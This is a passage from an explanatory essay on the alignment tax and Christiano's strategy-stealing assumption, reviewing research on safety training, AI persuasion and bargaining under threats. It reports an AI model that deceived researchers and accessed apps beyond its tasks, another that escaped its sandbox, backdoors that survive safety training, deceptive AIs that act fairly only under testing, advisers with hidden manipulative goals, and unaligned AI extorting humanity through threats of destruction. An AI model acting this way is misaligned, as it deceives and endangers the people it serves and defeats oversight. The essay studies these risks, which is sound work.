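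A separate program rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's score on tests of general knowledge, school maths or following instructions. For each of the ten failures, the agents found a method that passed this check and reduced the failure on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements persisted when Chen and colleagues used the methods on models up to 4.7 times larger. At about $4 an hour for each agent, a full search cost less than $1,000 in AI fees.

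They also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. For three of these, none of the researchers' ideas both reduced the failure and passed the ability check, so finding a fix without an obvious loss of capability isn't trivial. The comparison with the agents is unfair, though, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each failure.

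The ability check can also miss small losses, because it rejects a method only if the new score's margin of error lies entirely below the old score's. On a test with 500 questions and a score of about 60%, each margin would extend roughly 4 points either way, so a model could lose 8 points and still pass. The results are good evidence that fixes for known failures need not cause a large loss of ability, but they don't show that the loss is zero.

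### Delayed models

These experiments measure how much ability a model loses when its training succeeds. When training fails to make a model safe, its developer can lose months of work. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company had decided the model fell short on safety. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

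OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled it. The model was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, released in September, especially at working without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers may have waited only about a month longer for a better model. OpenAI hasn't published how much researcher time and computation it used on GPT-6.1 Astra.

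OpenAI had already slowed down that summer. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company paused some training after an unreleased model escaped the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI said it paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models. In mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold while the company gathered more evidence of alignment. OpenAI said meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In November it said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

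It is hard to tell how much of this delay counts as alignment tax. Some of the work protected computers from attack, and a developer of unaligned AI would probably want some of that protection too. The delays may well recur. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to document the safety of every training run of this kind before continuing it. If that takes two weeks each time, a company that trains four generations of models a year would lose eight weeks a year.

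### Could the tax be negative?

A company with lower standards could have released a model like GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but customers might not have wanted an assistant that deceives them and opens their apps without permission. Alignment can make a product better, and if the improvement is worth more than what the training costs, the alignment tax is negative.

Researchers disagree about whether to expect a loss of capability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as the general performance that safety training "inevitably" sacrifices. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey, concludes that the evidence doesn't justify assuming an unavoidable loss, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together. The later survey's conclusion is better supported, since the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models in Canale's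 review improved with training, and Sun and colleagues found losses that were small or absent on average.

However, those early gains were measured by comparing trained assistants with models that had only learned to continue text. Developers who don't care about safety also train their models to follow instructions, because customers want it. The alignment tax is how much less capable an aligned assistant is than the best one those developers can build, and it could still be positive.

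Customers also can't reject misbehaviour they don't notice. Suppose two accounting assistants are equally accurate, but one is honest and the other plans to steal money once it controls enough accounts. Until the theft, customers have no reason to pay more for the honest one.

An AI that is useless as a product may also still be a strong competitor. For example, it might ignore its user but be very good at gathering money for itself. A negative alignment tax in the market would reduce the pressure on companies to abandon aligned AI, which matters a great deal to Christiano's argument. But humans could still lose to an unaligned AI that already works for itself.

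### Systems too capable to check

In all of these experiments, someone could check the model's answers. A grader can tell whether a model refused to explain how to make a poison, and can look up the answer to a maths problem. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that existing tests could measure, and distinguished them from tasks where flawed human judgement might let errors through. Christiano's requirement also has to cover AI whose work people can't judge, such as a system that runs a port with plans too complicated to follow. Aligning such a system may take something like iterated amplification or ARC's explanations of neural networks, and nobody knows how much those methods would reduce its capability at that scale.

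Measurements on models of several sizes could at least show whether alignment takes more or less effort as models grow. Canale proposes setting a fixed safety level for each kind of failure and measuring how the effort needed to reach it grows with model size. In public data on small text classifiers, the computation needed to defend against attacks grew as size to the power of 0.60, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. In Canale's pilot on language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the computation needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size, while that needed to correct risky attitudes grew as size to the power of 0.48.

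These results are encouraging because the effort grew more slowly than the models. But it grew faster among the larger models, and Canale proved that measurements on small models can underestimate this growth. Suppose fixing flattery in a small model takes 100 hours and fixing deception takes 1 hour. If the effort grows as model size to the power of 0.5 for flattery and 1.5 for deception, a model ten times larger needs 348 hours in all, about 3.4 times the original 101. A model 10,000 times larger than the first needs about a million hours, almost all of them for deception.

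Another part of Canale's pilot comes closer to the problem of a deceptive AI. Canale planted a backdoor in each model, which is hidden bad behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Between 128 and 256 examples of safety training were enough to remove the behaviour if the training included the trigger. Without the trigger, the behaviour survived at four of the five model sizes. Ordinary safety training therefore usually left an unknown fault in place, and a measurement of the tax that counted only known faults would have made the tax on these models look small.

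The experiments also leave out the strongest possible rival. Researchers add safety training to an existing model, but developers who ignored alignment from the start might build something quite different, such as an AI that reasons in strings of numbers nobody can read, or one that learns by running thousands of companies for profit. If such a system were twice as productive as today's models, aligned AI would be far behind even if safety training did not reduce capability. Nobody has released such a system, so researchers cannot measure the gap.

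Better evidence would come from experiments in which the overseers know less than the model. Researchers could train one copy of a model using only the judgements of people or weaker AIs, and another using correct answers that the overseers never see. The difference between the two would show how much performance is lost by relying on weaker oversight. Canale's review cites studies in which weak overseers drew out only part of a strong model's ability, and in which oversight failed more often as the gap between overseer and model grew. So far, the alignment tax on such tasks looks clearly positive.

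Researchers could make the test harder by hiding faults in the models without telling the safety team what to look for. They could then measure how much capability the models lose as the team finds and removes the faults, and repeat the test on models of many sizes. The comparison would also need a rival model whose developers could use any method. Only the leading AI companies could afford to build one at full scale, and they would be creating the kind of system that alignment research is meant to prevent.

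## Can AI serve every human value equally well?

Suppose people can build a powerful AI that makes paperclips, but can't build one that helps them get what they want. Anyone who wants paperclips can then do very well by building the AI and letting it run. Nobody else can copy that strategy, because running the same AI only makes more paperclips. Christiano used this example to illustrate the first failure on the list of eleven, which breaks the premise that an aligned AI can gather resources as well as an unaligned one.

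An AI might also try to do whatever its users ask but be much better at achieving some of their goals than others. That AI is aligned by Christiano's definition, but the goals it serves well could slowly crowd out those it serves badly, even if nobody wanted that.

### Goals that are easy to measure

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how this could happen. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob find out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick test shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning can search through an enormous number of strategies, which helps the campaign a lot because votes are easy to count. Similarly, an AI could make people report more satisfaction without improving their lives, or reduce the number of reported crimes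 without preventing any.

At first, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. A city might ask residents whether anyone had robbed them, instead of counting reports to the police. Christiano expected finding better measures to become too complicated for people, who would pass the job to AI systems trained on another measure. Meanwhile, people really would be getting richer, so well-informed observers could disagree about whether anything had gone wrong. Christiano called this scenario "going out with a whimper".

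In a discussion of *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, Christiano explained that people and organisations with easily measured goals already tend to outcompete the rest, and that AI would increase their advantage. The argument doesn't depend on competition becoming fiercer.

One reader of *What failure looks like* doubted that this would do much harm, arguing that people often apply a new method too widely but soon discover where it stops working. The reader's example was George Dantzig, a mathematician who invented a fast method for finding the best combination of many quantities. In the early 1950s Dantzig used a computer to plan his own diet. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next plan included 200 stock cubes a day. Dantzig eventually gave up and chose a diet by common sense.

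Other readers replied that Dantzig could ignore the computer's advice, whereas an AI that acts on its own could do harm before anyone noticed, and its mistakes might be less obvious than recommending a tank of vinegar. One of them thought the danger would arise only when AI was responsible for most of the economy, perhaps more than 90%. That has never happened, so Dantzig's experience is only mildly reassuring.

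### Faster progress on checkable tasks

Developers now train AI by trial and error on many tasks whose results a computer can check. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that some tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), gives three conditions for this kind of training: the AI can start again after each attempt, it can make many attempts, and something scores them automatically. Fixing a bug in a program usually meets all three conditions, but raising a happy child meets none.

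Measurements of recent progress fit this explanation, but don't prove it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. Progress had not sped up on another test, WeirdML V2, even though a computer marks that test too. Epoch AI suggested that developers had not focused their training on its format, which gives models no external tools. The difference may therefore reflect what developers chose to train for, rather than what can be measured.

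*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a similar gap in 2026. The best models could translate Bun, a large program for running JavaScript, into another programming language in a week, but they struggled to do original research from start to finish.

This is good evidence that AI's skills are uneven, but weaker evidence that AI will favour some human values. Skills learned on checkable tasks may also help with other work. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Toner treats the size of this spillover as one of the main uncertainties about AI progress, along with how many more kinds of work a computer could grade. Researchers have no standard measure of the spillover. They could divide the gain on uncheckable tasks by the gain on checkable ones, so gains of 8 points and 20 points would give a spillover of 0.4. But people would have to judge the uncheckable tasks,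 and a more persuasive AI might get higher marks without doing better work.

The gap could also grow. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the cost of having AI do a task and the cost of checking the result. If the cost of doing tasks falls faster than the cost of checking them, companies can afford a growing amount of AI work that they can't afford to check. Automation also leaves fewer junior jobs in which people could learn to check such work. These predictions come from a mathematical model rather than measurements of the economy.

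### Measuring whether AI favours some goals

Hubinger (2019), in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, tried to define precisely what it would mean for an AI to serve different goals equally well. He called a procedure value-neutral if using it to pursue every goal in some set doesn't change how resources are divided among those goals. Suppose a family divides its savings equally between making money and improving its town, and uses the same AI for both. If the AI is value-neutral, neither project should end up with a larger share of the resources.

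Hubinger thought value-neutrality could help people oversee AI. An AI might need a strategy to stay competitive but be unable to justify every detail to its overseers. If it could prove that the strategy was value-neutral, the overseers could approve it anyway.

Hubinger's first formula measured how much each goal gained compared with doing nothing, then took the standard deviation of those gains. A reader pointed out that an AI can increase the number of paperclips but not the number of perpetual motion machines, so even a perfectly fair AI would seem to favour paperclips.

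In 2020 Hubinger proposed a definition based on how selective the AI is, instead of how much it achieves:

1. Take all the actions an AI could choose, with a probability distribution over them, and rank them by how well they serve a goal *U*.
2. Imagine a *quantiliser*, a system that picks at random from the top fraction *q* of these actions. If *q* is 0.1, it picks from the best tenth, which is roughly like drawing ten actions and choosing the best.
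3. Find the largest *q* at which the quantiliser serves *U* at least as well as the AI does. (Hubinger wrote "smallest", but a smaller fraction makes the quantiliser better, so the definition needs the largest.)
4. The AI's optimisation power for *U* is −log₂ *q*, measured in bits.

An AI with 1 bit of power does as well as a random choice from the best half of the actions. Each extra bit halves that fraction, so an AI with 10 bits does as well as a random choice from the best 1 in 1,024.

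Now let *train* be a procedure that takes a goal and produces an AI to pursue it, and let *Y* be the set of goals people might want to give it. The procedure is compatible with strategy-stealing if this standard deviation is small:

stdev { opt(*U*, *train*(*U*)) for every *U* in *Y* }

Here opt(*U*, *M*) is the optimisation power of AI *M* for goal *U*. Suppose a procedure produces an AI with 20 bits of power when the goal is profit and 5 bits when the goal is wellbeing. The first AI does as well as picking at random from the best millionth or so of actions, and the second does as well as picking at random from the best 1/32. The average is 12.5 bits, and each figure is 7.5 bits away from it, so the standard deviation is 7.5 bits.

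The definition measures fairness between goals, not ability, so a procedure that gave 5 bits for both goals would have a standard deviation of 0 even though its AIs would be weak. The standard deviation can also be low when one important goal, such as wellbeing, is neglected. If an AI has 20 bits of power for each of 99 other goals and 5 bits for that one, the standard deviation is only about 1.5.

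Ranking the actions makes hard and easy goals comparable, but it doesn't help with the goal of building a perpetual motion machine. All actions serve that goal equally badly, so even the best AI gets 0 bits for it. Hubinger said that we could exclude such goals by also requiring that choosing from a smaller top fraction of the actions always gives a better result.

To show why this property matters, Hubinger imagined an AI aligned with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Pichai presumably wants Google to make money, but he also wants his family to be safe, other people to be happy and the world to be in good shape. Suppose the AI tries to do whatever he asks but is much better at making money than at furthering his other goals. He might give it a lot of power to make money without realising that his other values will lose out. Or he might see the danger and do it anyway, because Google's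 competitors use similar systems.

A reader asked why people couldn't tell an AI to go slowly on the goals it understands until it learns to serve the others. They could, but this restraint would be an alignment tax, because Google would make less money than a competitor that didn't hold back.

### Objections to the definition

The number of bits depends on the probability distribution over actions. Hubinger suggested a universal prior, which gives more weight to programs with shorter descriptions. Under this prior, an AI that searches equally well for profit and wellbeing can look biased. Suppose its search program takes 1,000 bits to describe, and adding a goal takes 10 bits for profit or 300 for wellbeing. If no shorter program does as well, the AI's power will be about 1,010 bits for profit and 1,300 for wellbeing.

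The reader who raised this problem suggested correcting for the length of the goal's description, and Hubinger agreed. Subtracting that length leaves 1,000 bits for each goal. Another reader wasn't sure the original variation between goals was a mistake. An AI with one goal written into its code can't serve any other until someone rewrites it, and a good definition might need to reflect that.

A third reader pointed out that a universal prior can count an enormous program as simple. Suppose someone in a universe with very simple laws writes out trillions of pages of code in a prominent place. Directions to that place would be a short description of the whole program.

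A deceptive AI might also treat all goals equally during testing but not afterward. Hubinger replied that the test should examine the algorithm inside the AI instead of its outputs, but conceded that this wouldn't rule out every trick. Testing for value-neutrality would therefore require much of the understanding of neural networks that ARC is still trying to develop.

### One AI or many competitors?

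Hubinger's definition describes a single AI or training procedure, while Christiano's assumption compares humans with their rivals. Dai noticed that Hubinger had been switching between the two ideas, sometimes asking whether an AI can match the strategies of other agents in the world and sometimes asking whether copies of the same AI, each working for a different value, would do equally well.

Suppose a charity's AI serves all of its goals equally well, but an unaligned rival is twice as capable at everything. The AI meets Hubinger's definition, but the charity still loses influence. Now suppose every company has the same AI, which is excellent at making money and poor at improving people's lives. No company falls behind another, but they end up pursuing profit over the better lives that everyone wants.

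Hubinger expected the first powerful AIs to be very similar, because copying a system is easier than designing a new one. If so, the two questions would largely have the same answer. Hubinger's definition also applies if there is only one powerful AI.

### Inaccessible information

Pichai might try to get around this by letting the AI make money now, as flexible influence, and spending it on his other values later. That works only if he keeps control of the money, and *What failure looks like* lists wealth on paper as easy to measure but effective control over resources as hard to measure. An AI trained to increase the balance on a bank statement might do so while someone else gained control of the account.

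In 2020 Christiano described this as a problem of inaccessible information. A fact is accessible if people can check it, or if an AI trained on checkable facts would also report it correctly. All other facts are inaccessible. For instance, people can check what Alice says, but not what she is thinking. An AI may need a lot of information about her thoughts to predict her words, but people can't easily train it to report that information.

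Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a world where people have machine learning but haven't discovered Newton's laws. They could train a model on a few hundred days of observations to predict the positions of the planets. They could check its predictions against the sky, but accurate predictions alone would not give them a theory of gravity.

Predictions might be enough for planets, but in a contest for influence people also need to know whether a plan puts them in a good position. Christiano imagined a company that makes every decision by testing which option most improves a few easily checked figures. It would neglect its code, lose its customers' goodwill and get into trouble with regulators, because the figures don't measure these things. People who could use only accessible facts might lose to unaligned AI in the same way.

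Unaligned AI has an advantage here because it can act on what it knows without reporting it to anyone. Suppose an AI works out that a company's main ally is about to abandon it. An unaligned AI that owns the company can start looking for another ally. An AI working for human owners may know just as much and still tell them that everything is fine, which is the problem that work on eliciting latent knowledge tries to solve.

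Humans also need training to produce a specific ability in their AI, which is to judge how well they are really doing. An unaligned AI can become dangerous by acquiring any long-term goal that benefits from influence. Christiano's example was an AI that learns to maximise its reward over the next 50 minutes and then turns out to be able to plan for the next 50 years.

This weakens Christiano's earlier assurance to Dai that an AI would gather resources its users had overlooked, because they would want it to on reflection. In 2020 Dai asked whether what people would want on reflection might be inaccessible too. Christiano agreed that it might, because what they would want depends on how good their situation really is. He said that if unaligned AIs recognise a valuable resource and aligned ones can't, researchers have failed to build competitive aligned AI.

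Researchers disagreed about whether they could solve this problem. One reviewer expected an unavoidable trade-off between safety and performance. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips can use everything it knows to plan for that, whereas an AI trained through human judgement has to work out what people would conclude, which is only an indirect guide to what is good for them. Shah was more hopeful because human reasoning seems to stay reliable over long periods of thought, and AI reasoning might also carry over to questions nobody can check. If it did, the remaining danger would be that the AI applied this reasoning to the wrong goals.

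## What if human bodies and minds are easy to attack?

Suppose from here on that researchers solve these problems, so that the alignment tax is zero and AI serves every human value equally well. Humans could still lose influence, because their AI works for living people, and an opponent can hurt those people or change their minds. An AI that only maximizes paperclips doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't need to protect people or follow their wishes.

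### Threats to people's lives

In the fourth failure on Christiano's list, an AI threatens to release an engineered disease or wreck the ecosystems people rely on. Carrying out the threat would do the AI little harm because it doesn't eat, breathe or fall ill, so humans can't make the same threat in return. How much the AI could gain depends on how the two sides bargain, but humans would have to spend resources on protection in any case.

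Carlsmith distinguishes labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. When parents hire a security guard, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents care about. A stronger guard helps, but an attacker can still target the children. An aligned AI is in a similar position even if it matches its rivals at everything, because it has to protect several billion people whom those rivals can attack.

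More fundamentally, Christiano argues that people are also the source of the AI's instructions. "Do what this person wants" is a short description of a goal only while the person exists. Suppose an AI works for Maria. While she is alive, it can ask her questions and see which of two options she prefers. If she dies, it needs a full account of her values, including her views on questions nobody had thought to ask her, such as what to do with other planets. People who gather flexible influence therefore have to survive until they decide how to use it. An AI with the goal of making paperclips doesn't have this problem, because its goal doesn't refer to any person.

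### Infrastructure, shelter and storage

One reply is that machines are fragile too. Christiano pointed out that values built into machines rely on complex infrastructure, which could be a greater or lesser weakness than people's reliance on ecosystems. An AI needs chips, electricity and cooling. At first it would also need human workers to maintain these systems, which would give it a strong reason to keep them alive.

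That protection ends once robots can do the work. Humans' own AI also needs chips and electricity, so humans have that weakness in addition to their vulnerable bodies and minds, while the unaligned AI has only the first. The unaligned AI can also keep copies of itself in many places, which people can't do.

Another response is to shelter people. A new disease is hard to defend against today because it can spread around the world in weeks, while a vaccine takes months to develop, make and distribute. But masks and filtered air can protect people from a disease nobody has identified yet, and stored food helps if crops fail.

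The cost of such protection depends mostly on how many people there are. At $1,000 per person per year, protecting 8 billion people would cost $8 trillion, or about 7% of what the world produces. If AI made the economy ten times larger and the population stayed the same, the cost would fall to 0.7% of output. Protecting everyone could therefore be a heavy burden at first but become much easier to afford as the economy grows, unless attacks improved faster than defences.

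Sheltering a few thousand people would cost far less than protecting everyone, and it could save humanity from extinction. But everyone left outside would die and have no say in the future, because the survivors' AI could consult only the survivors.

The extreme option is to put people in cold storage while their AI competes for them, and revive them when it is safe. Christiano considered this workable. He thought most people would be very unhappy if it became necessary, but that it almost certainly wouldn't. Nobody can yet freeze a person and bring them back. People in storage also can't check what their AI is doing, so a small flaw in its alignment could go uncorrected for centuries.

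If humans start with 99% of the world's resources and have time to prepare, they can probably protect their bodies. The greatest danger comes early, when an AI can already attack and most people have no shelter.

### Changing what a person wants

The fifth failure is that an opponent can interfere with Maria's AI without killing her. If the AI's goal is whatever she wants, the opponent can change that goal by changing her mind. A thief who can't break into the AI might still talk her into telling it to hand over the money. Humans can't do the same to an AI with a fixed goal, because it doesn't take instructions from anyone they could persuade.

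Maria could protect herself from manipulation by speaking to nobody and reading only what her AI had checked. But most people want to talk to their friends, and talking to others is part of how they work out what they value. If Maria never hears a new argument, she may never discover that she was wrong.

A compromise is to let AI systems compete for flexible influence while the people who will decide how to use it think about the future away from the competition. This gives rivals fewer chances to reach those people. However, the people are still in contact with one another, so an opponent who persuades one of them may reach the rest.

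Maria's AI could also follow a version of her that nobody has manipulated. Christiano mentioned this possibility to Dai, describing "a hypothetical version of the user who is more secure", but had no strong view on whether an AI should defer to that version or to the actual user. An AI that did this would have to decide which of Maria's changes of mind to respect. If she became vegetarian after a long conversation with a friend and the AI treated this as manipulation, it would be overruling her.

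### How far can AI move people?

How much isolation people need depends on how persuasive AI is. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models for about nine minutes on average. Before and after the conversation, participants rated out of 100 how much they agreed with a political statement. The researchers compared them with people no AI had tried to persuade.

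A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions by about 10 points, roughly 40% more than a 200-word message written by the same model. The researchers estimated that combining the most effective methods would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they initially disagreed.

Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than 1 point. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive. When a small, freely available model chose its replies this way, its effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which matched one version of GPT-4o. An opponent therefore wouldn't need the best AI to be persuasive.

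*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people, including 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and earned bonuses for success. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did.

Much of the AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. But the AI and these debaters each still moved people by nearly 10 points. Slowing AI down would therefore remove only part of the risk, and people who avoided AI could still be persuaded by other people.

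AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which a conversation with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and the methods that changed opinions most weren't the best at getting signatures. An unaligned AI might therefore not need to change anyone's values, because it could look for people whose values already suit its plans and encourage them to act.

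The study closest to Christiano's concern is much smaller. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for a stricter judgement if the rating was below the midpoint and a more lenient one if it was above. Ratings moved towards the chatbot's position in both cases.

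The chatbot always pushed participants towards the middle of the scale, which makes the result harder to interpret. People who give an extreme rating once tend to give a less extreme one next time, even if nobody has talked to them. Ratings stayed the same for acts that participants didn't discuss in moral terms, but those ratings had started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this tendency as the explanation. A larger study that sometimes pushed people away from the middle would settle whether the chatbot caused the change.

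### How long do the changes last?

A change of mind matters most to the long-run future if it lasts. Several of the experiments measured this by contacting participants again.

| Experiment | Effect straight afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues: GPT-4o on political opinions | About 10 points out of 100 | 36–42% of it remained after one month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues: several AI models on political opinions | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
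| The same experiments: human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero |
| The same researchers: AI asking for a charity donation from a £1 bonus | 21 pence more per person | No detectable effect after about 4.5 months |
| Teng and colleagues: AI arguing for more lenient moral judgements | 0.5 points on a nine-point scale | 0.7 points after two weeks |

Teng and colleagues say their effect grew over the two weeks, but the increase was small enough to be due to chance. In the larger experiments, most of the effect disappeared within months.

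That is reassuring about a single conversation, but an opponent could hold many. If each conversation added a 10-point shift and 40% of any shift remained after a month, monthly conversations would eventually produce a total shift of about 17 points, and weekly ones around 50.

But later conversations might work less well than the first. In Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, people took a ten-question quiz for money while an AI or another person tried to talk them into a right or wrong answer. The AI's influence weakened as the quiz went on, but the human persuaders' influence did not. Participants could learn that the AI's advice was often bad. An AI that gave good advice for years and misled its user once would be harder to catch.

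None of these experiments tested whether AI could make people give up something important. Most participants were also paid, and few people would otherwise spend fifteen minutes arguing about politics with a machine. The results show that AI can change opinions and prompt small actions, which makes the fifth failure plausible, but not that it could persuade a cautious person to hand over a fortune, let alone persuade most of humanity.

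### Protection without isolation

People could also talk to strangers with a trusted AI listening in. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Wardens* with 120 people who made four decisions, such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. In two of the four, their AI adviser had a hidden goal and achieved it 65.4% of the time. When a second AI read the conversation and privately warned the user of possible manipulation, the rate fell to 30.4%.

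The second AI was a weaker model than the adviser and couldn't block anything the adviser wrote. If the alignment tax were zero, humans could use a second AI as capable as the attacker, which might work better.

The warnings also made people more suspicious of honest advisers, whose success fell by 8.6 percentage points. Losing some honest advice is a much smaller sacrifice than isolation. But a manipulator who succeeds three times in ten is still a serious danger to someone who controls a large share of the world's resources. Such a person could require two others to approve any important decision. If the attacker had an independent 30% chance of persuading each of the three, it would persuade all of them less than 3% of the time. The real figure could be higher, because an argument that worked on one might well work on the others.

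Simpler measures may also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short general warning that people read before talking to a persuasive AI, and found that the warning gave them some protection.

### Are some values easier to spread?

The sixth failure, asymmetric persuasion, can happen even if all AI is aligned. Two groups of humans may have equally good AI and argue equally hard for their values, but one group's values may be easier to spread. The other group can't copy this advantage without changing what it argues for. Christiano imagined that a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, might win people over more easily than subtler values would.

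Even a slight advantage in persuasion could matter over time. Suppose two groups start with equal numbers and resources, and people take their resources with them when they change sides. If the first group wins over 3% of the second each year and loses 2% of its own members, it will have about 59% of the resources after 45 years, and eventually 60%. Values also change slowly between generations, but AI could make deliberate persuasion much faster and cheaper.

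Experiments have mostly compared true and false claims, not competing values. The comparison is still useful because false beliefs can help a group spread its values. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it, and in most of the experiments the AI was free to lie.

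When a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100, and when it argued against the theory, belief fell by 12.1. With the ordinary version, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. The gap between the rise and the fall was not statistically significant for either version, so on average the AI was about as persuasive when arguing for falsehood as when arguing for truth.

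The truth had some advantages. With the first version, 16% of people who heard the case against the theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In a later experiment, people also became much more willing to post against a theory after hearing the case against it, while the case for it had little effect on what they would post. When an AI corrected the false claims straight after the conversation, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start, though a correction months later might not work as well.

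In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people chose the AI's answer 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% when it was wrong. That gap overstates the advantage of truth, because many people would have chosen the right answer without the AI. If 70% would have done so, the AI raised the share choosing the right answer by about 19 points when it was honest, and the share choosing the wrong answer by about 16 points when it lied.

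These experiments also suggest that an honest AI can be nearly as persuasive as one that can lie, provided it argues for the truth. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, it became about two-thirds less persuasive when promoting conspiracy theories (4.6 points) but stayed about as persuasive when arguing against them (11.0 points). In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues likewise found that telling a model to invent information led it to make more false claims but didn't make it more persuasive.

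Honesty didn't make the AI more persuasive either. In the contest with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no link between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and whether people thought the persuader had lied. If audiences can't tell when they are being lied to, a group that spreads comforting falsehoods may do as well as one that tells the truth.

Some beliefs are clearly easier to shift than others. Across Costello and colleagues' experiments, the gap in belief between people who heard the case for a theory and those who heard the case against it was about 39 points for the claim that 9/11 was an inside job, but only 18 for a cover-up at Area 51. None of this settles whether some values are easier to spread than others, such as kindness compared with ambition. To test that, researchers could have equally capable AIs argue for opposing values over many months and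 see which values gained and kept supporters.

AI companies can also create an asymmetry. Costello and colleagues told four newer models to promote conspiracy theories. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Arguing against the theory is welcome when it is false, but a company could use the same control over what its model argues to favour its own politics or interests. Groups whose values the best models refused to defend would then fall behind, even if everyone had access to the same AI.

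## What can reckless or threatening agents do that others cannot copy?

Even if nobody could attack or manipulate individual people, an agent could gain influence by being willing to lose the whole world. It could threaten to destroy everything, or use a technology that risks doing so. Humans could do the same things, but they would gain little, because they hold 99% of what would be lost.

### Bargaining under a threat

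In value-sensitive bargaining, the seventh failure on Christiano's list, a minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets a larger share. John Nash's bargaining rule gives a way to calculate how much the threat could be worth. Each side has a fallback, which is what it gets if they fail to agree. Under the rule, the two sides split resources so as to maximise the product of their gains over their fallbacks. If both value resources in proportion to the amount, each gets its fallback plus half of what is left after both fallbacks are subtracted from the total.

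The table applies the rule to 100 units of resources, of which humans hold 99 and an unaligned AI holds 1.

| If they fail to agree | Human fallback | AI fallback | Humans get | AI gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side keeps what it has | 99 | 1 | 99 | 1 |
| A war destroys a fifth of each side's resources | 79.2 | 0.8 | 89.2 | 10.8 |
| The AI destroys everything | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Humans destroy only the AI's resources | 99 | 0 | 99.5 | 0.5 |

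A credible threat to destroy everything raises the AI's share from 1% to 50% without the AI gathering any resources. Even an ordinary war that hurts both sides in proportion would help the AI, because humans have far more to lose.

Making the same threat gains humans nothing. If the AI has already made it, both fallbacks are zero and a second threat doesn't change them. If the AI hasn't made it, a human threat to destroy everything would reduce the humans' share from 99 to 50. Threatening only the AI's resources makes more sense, but it gains humans just half a unit because the AI has so little to lose.

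The AI could get even more by threatening something worse than destruction, such as creating vast numbers of suffering beings. If humans valued that fallback at −50 units, Nash's rule would give them 25 units and the AI 75.

These figures depend heavily on the model. For example, the even split treats humans as one party. If 99 human groups bargained separately and any of them could reject the deal, all 100 parties would have a fallback of zero and each would get 1%. Humans would keep their 99%, but only because any one group's refusal would end the world. If humans stayed united and nine AIs made separate threats, humans would get only 10%.

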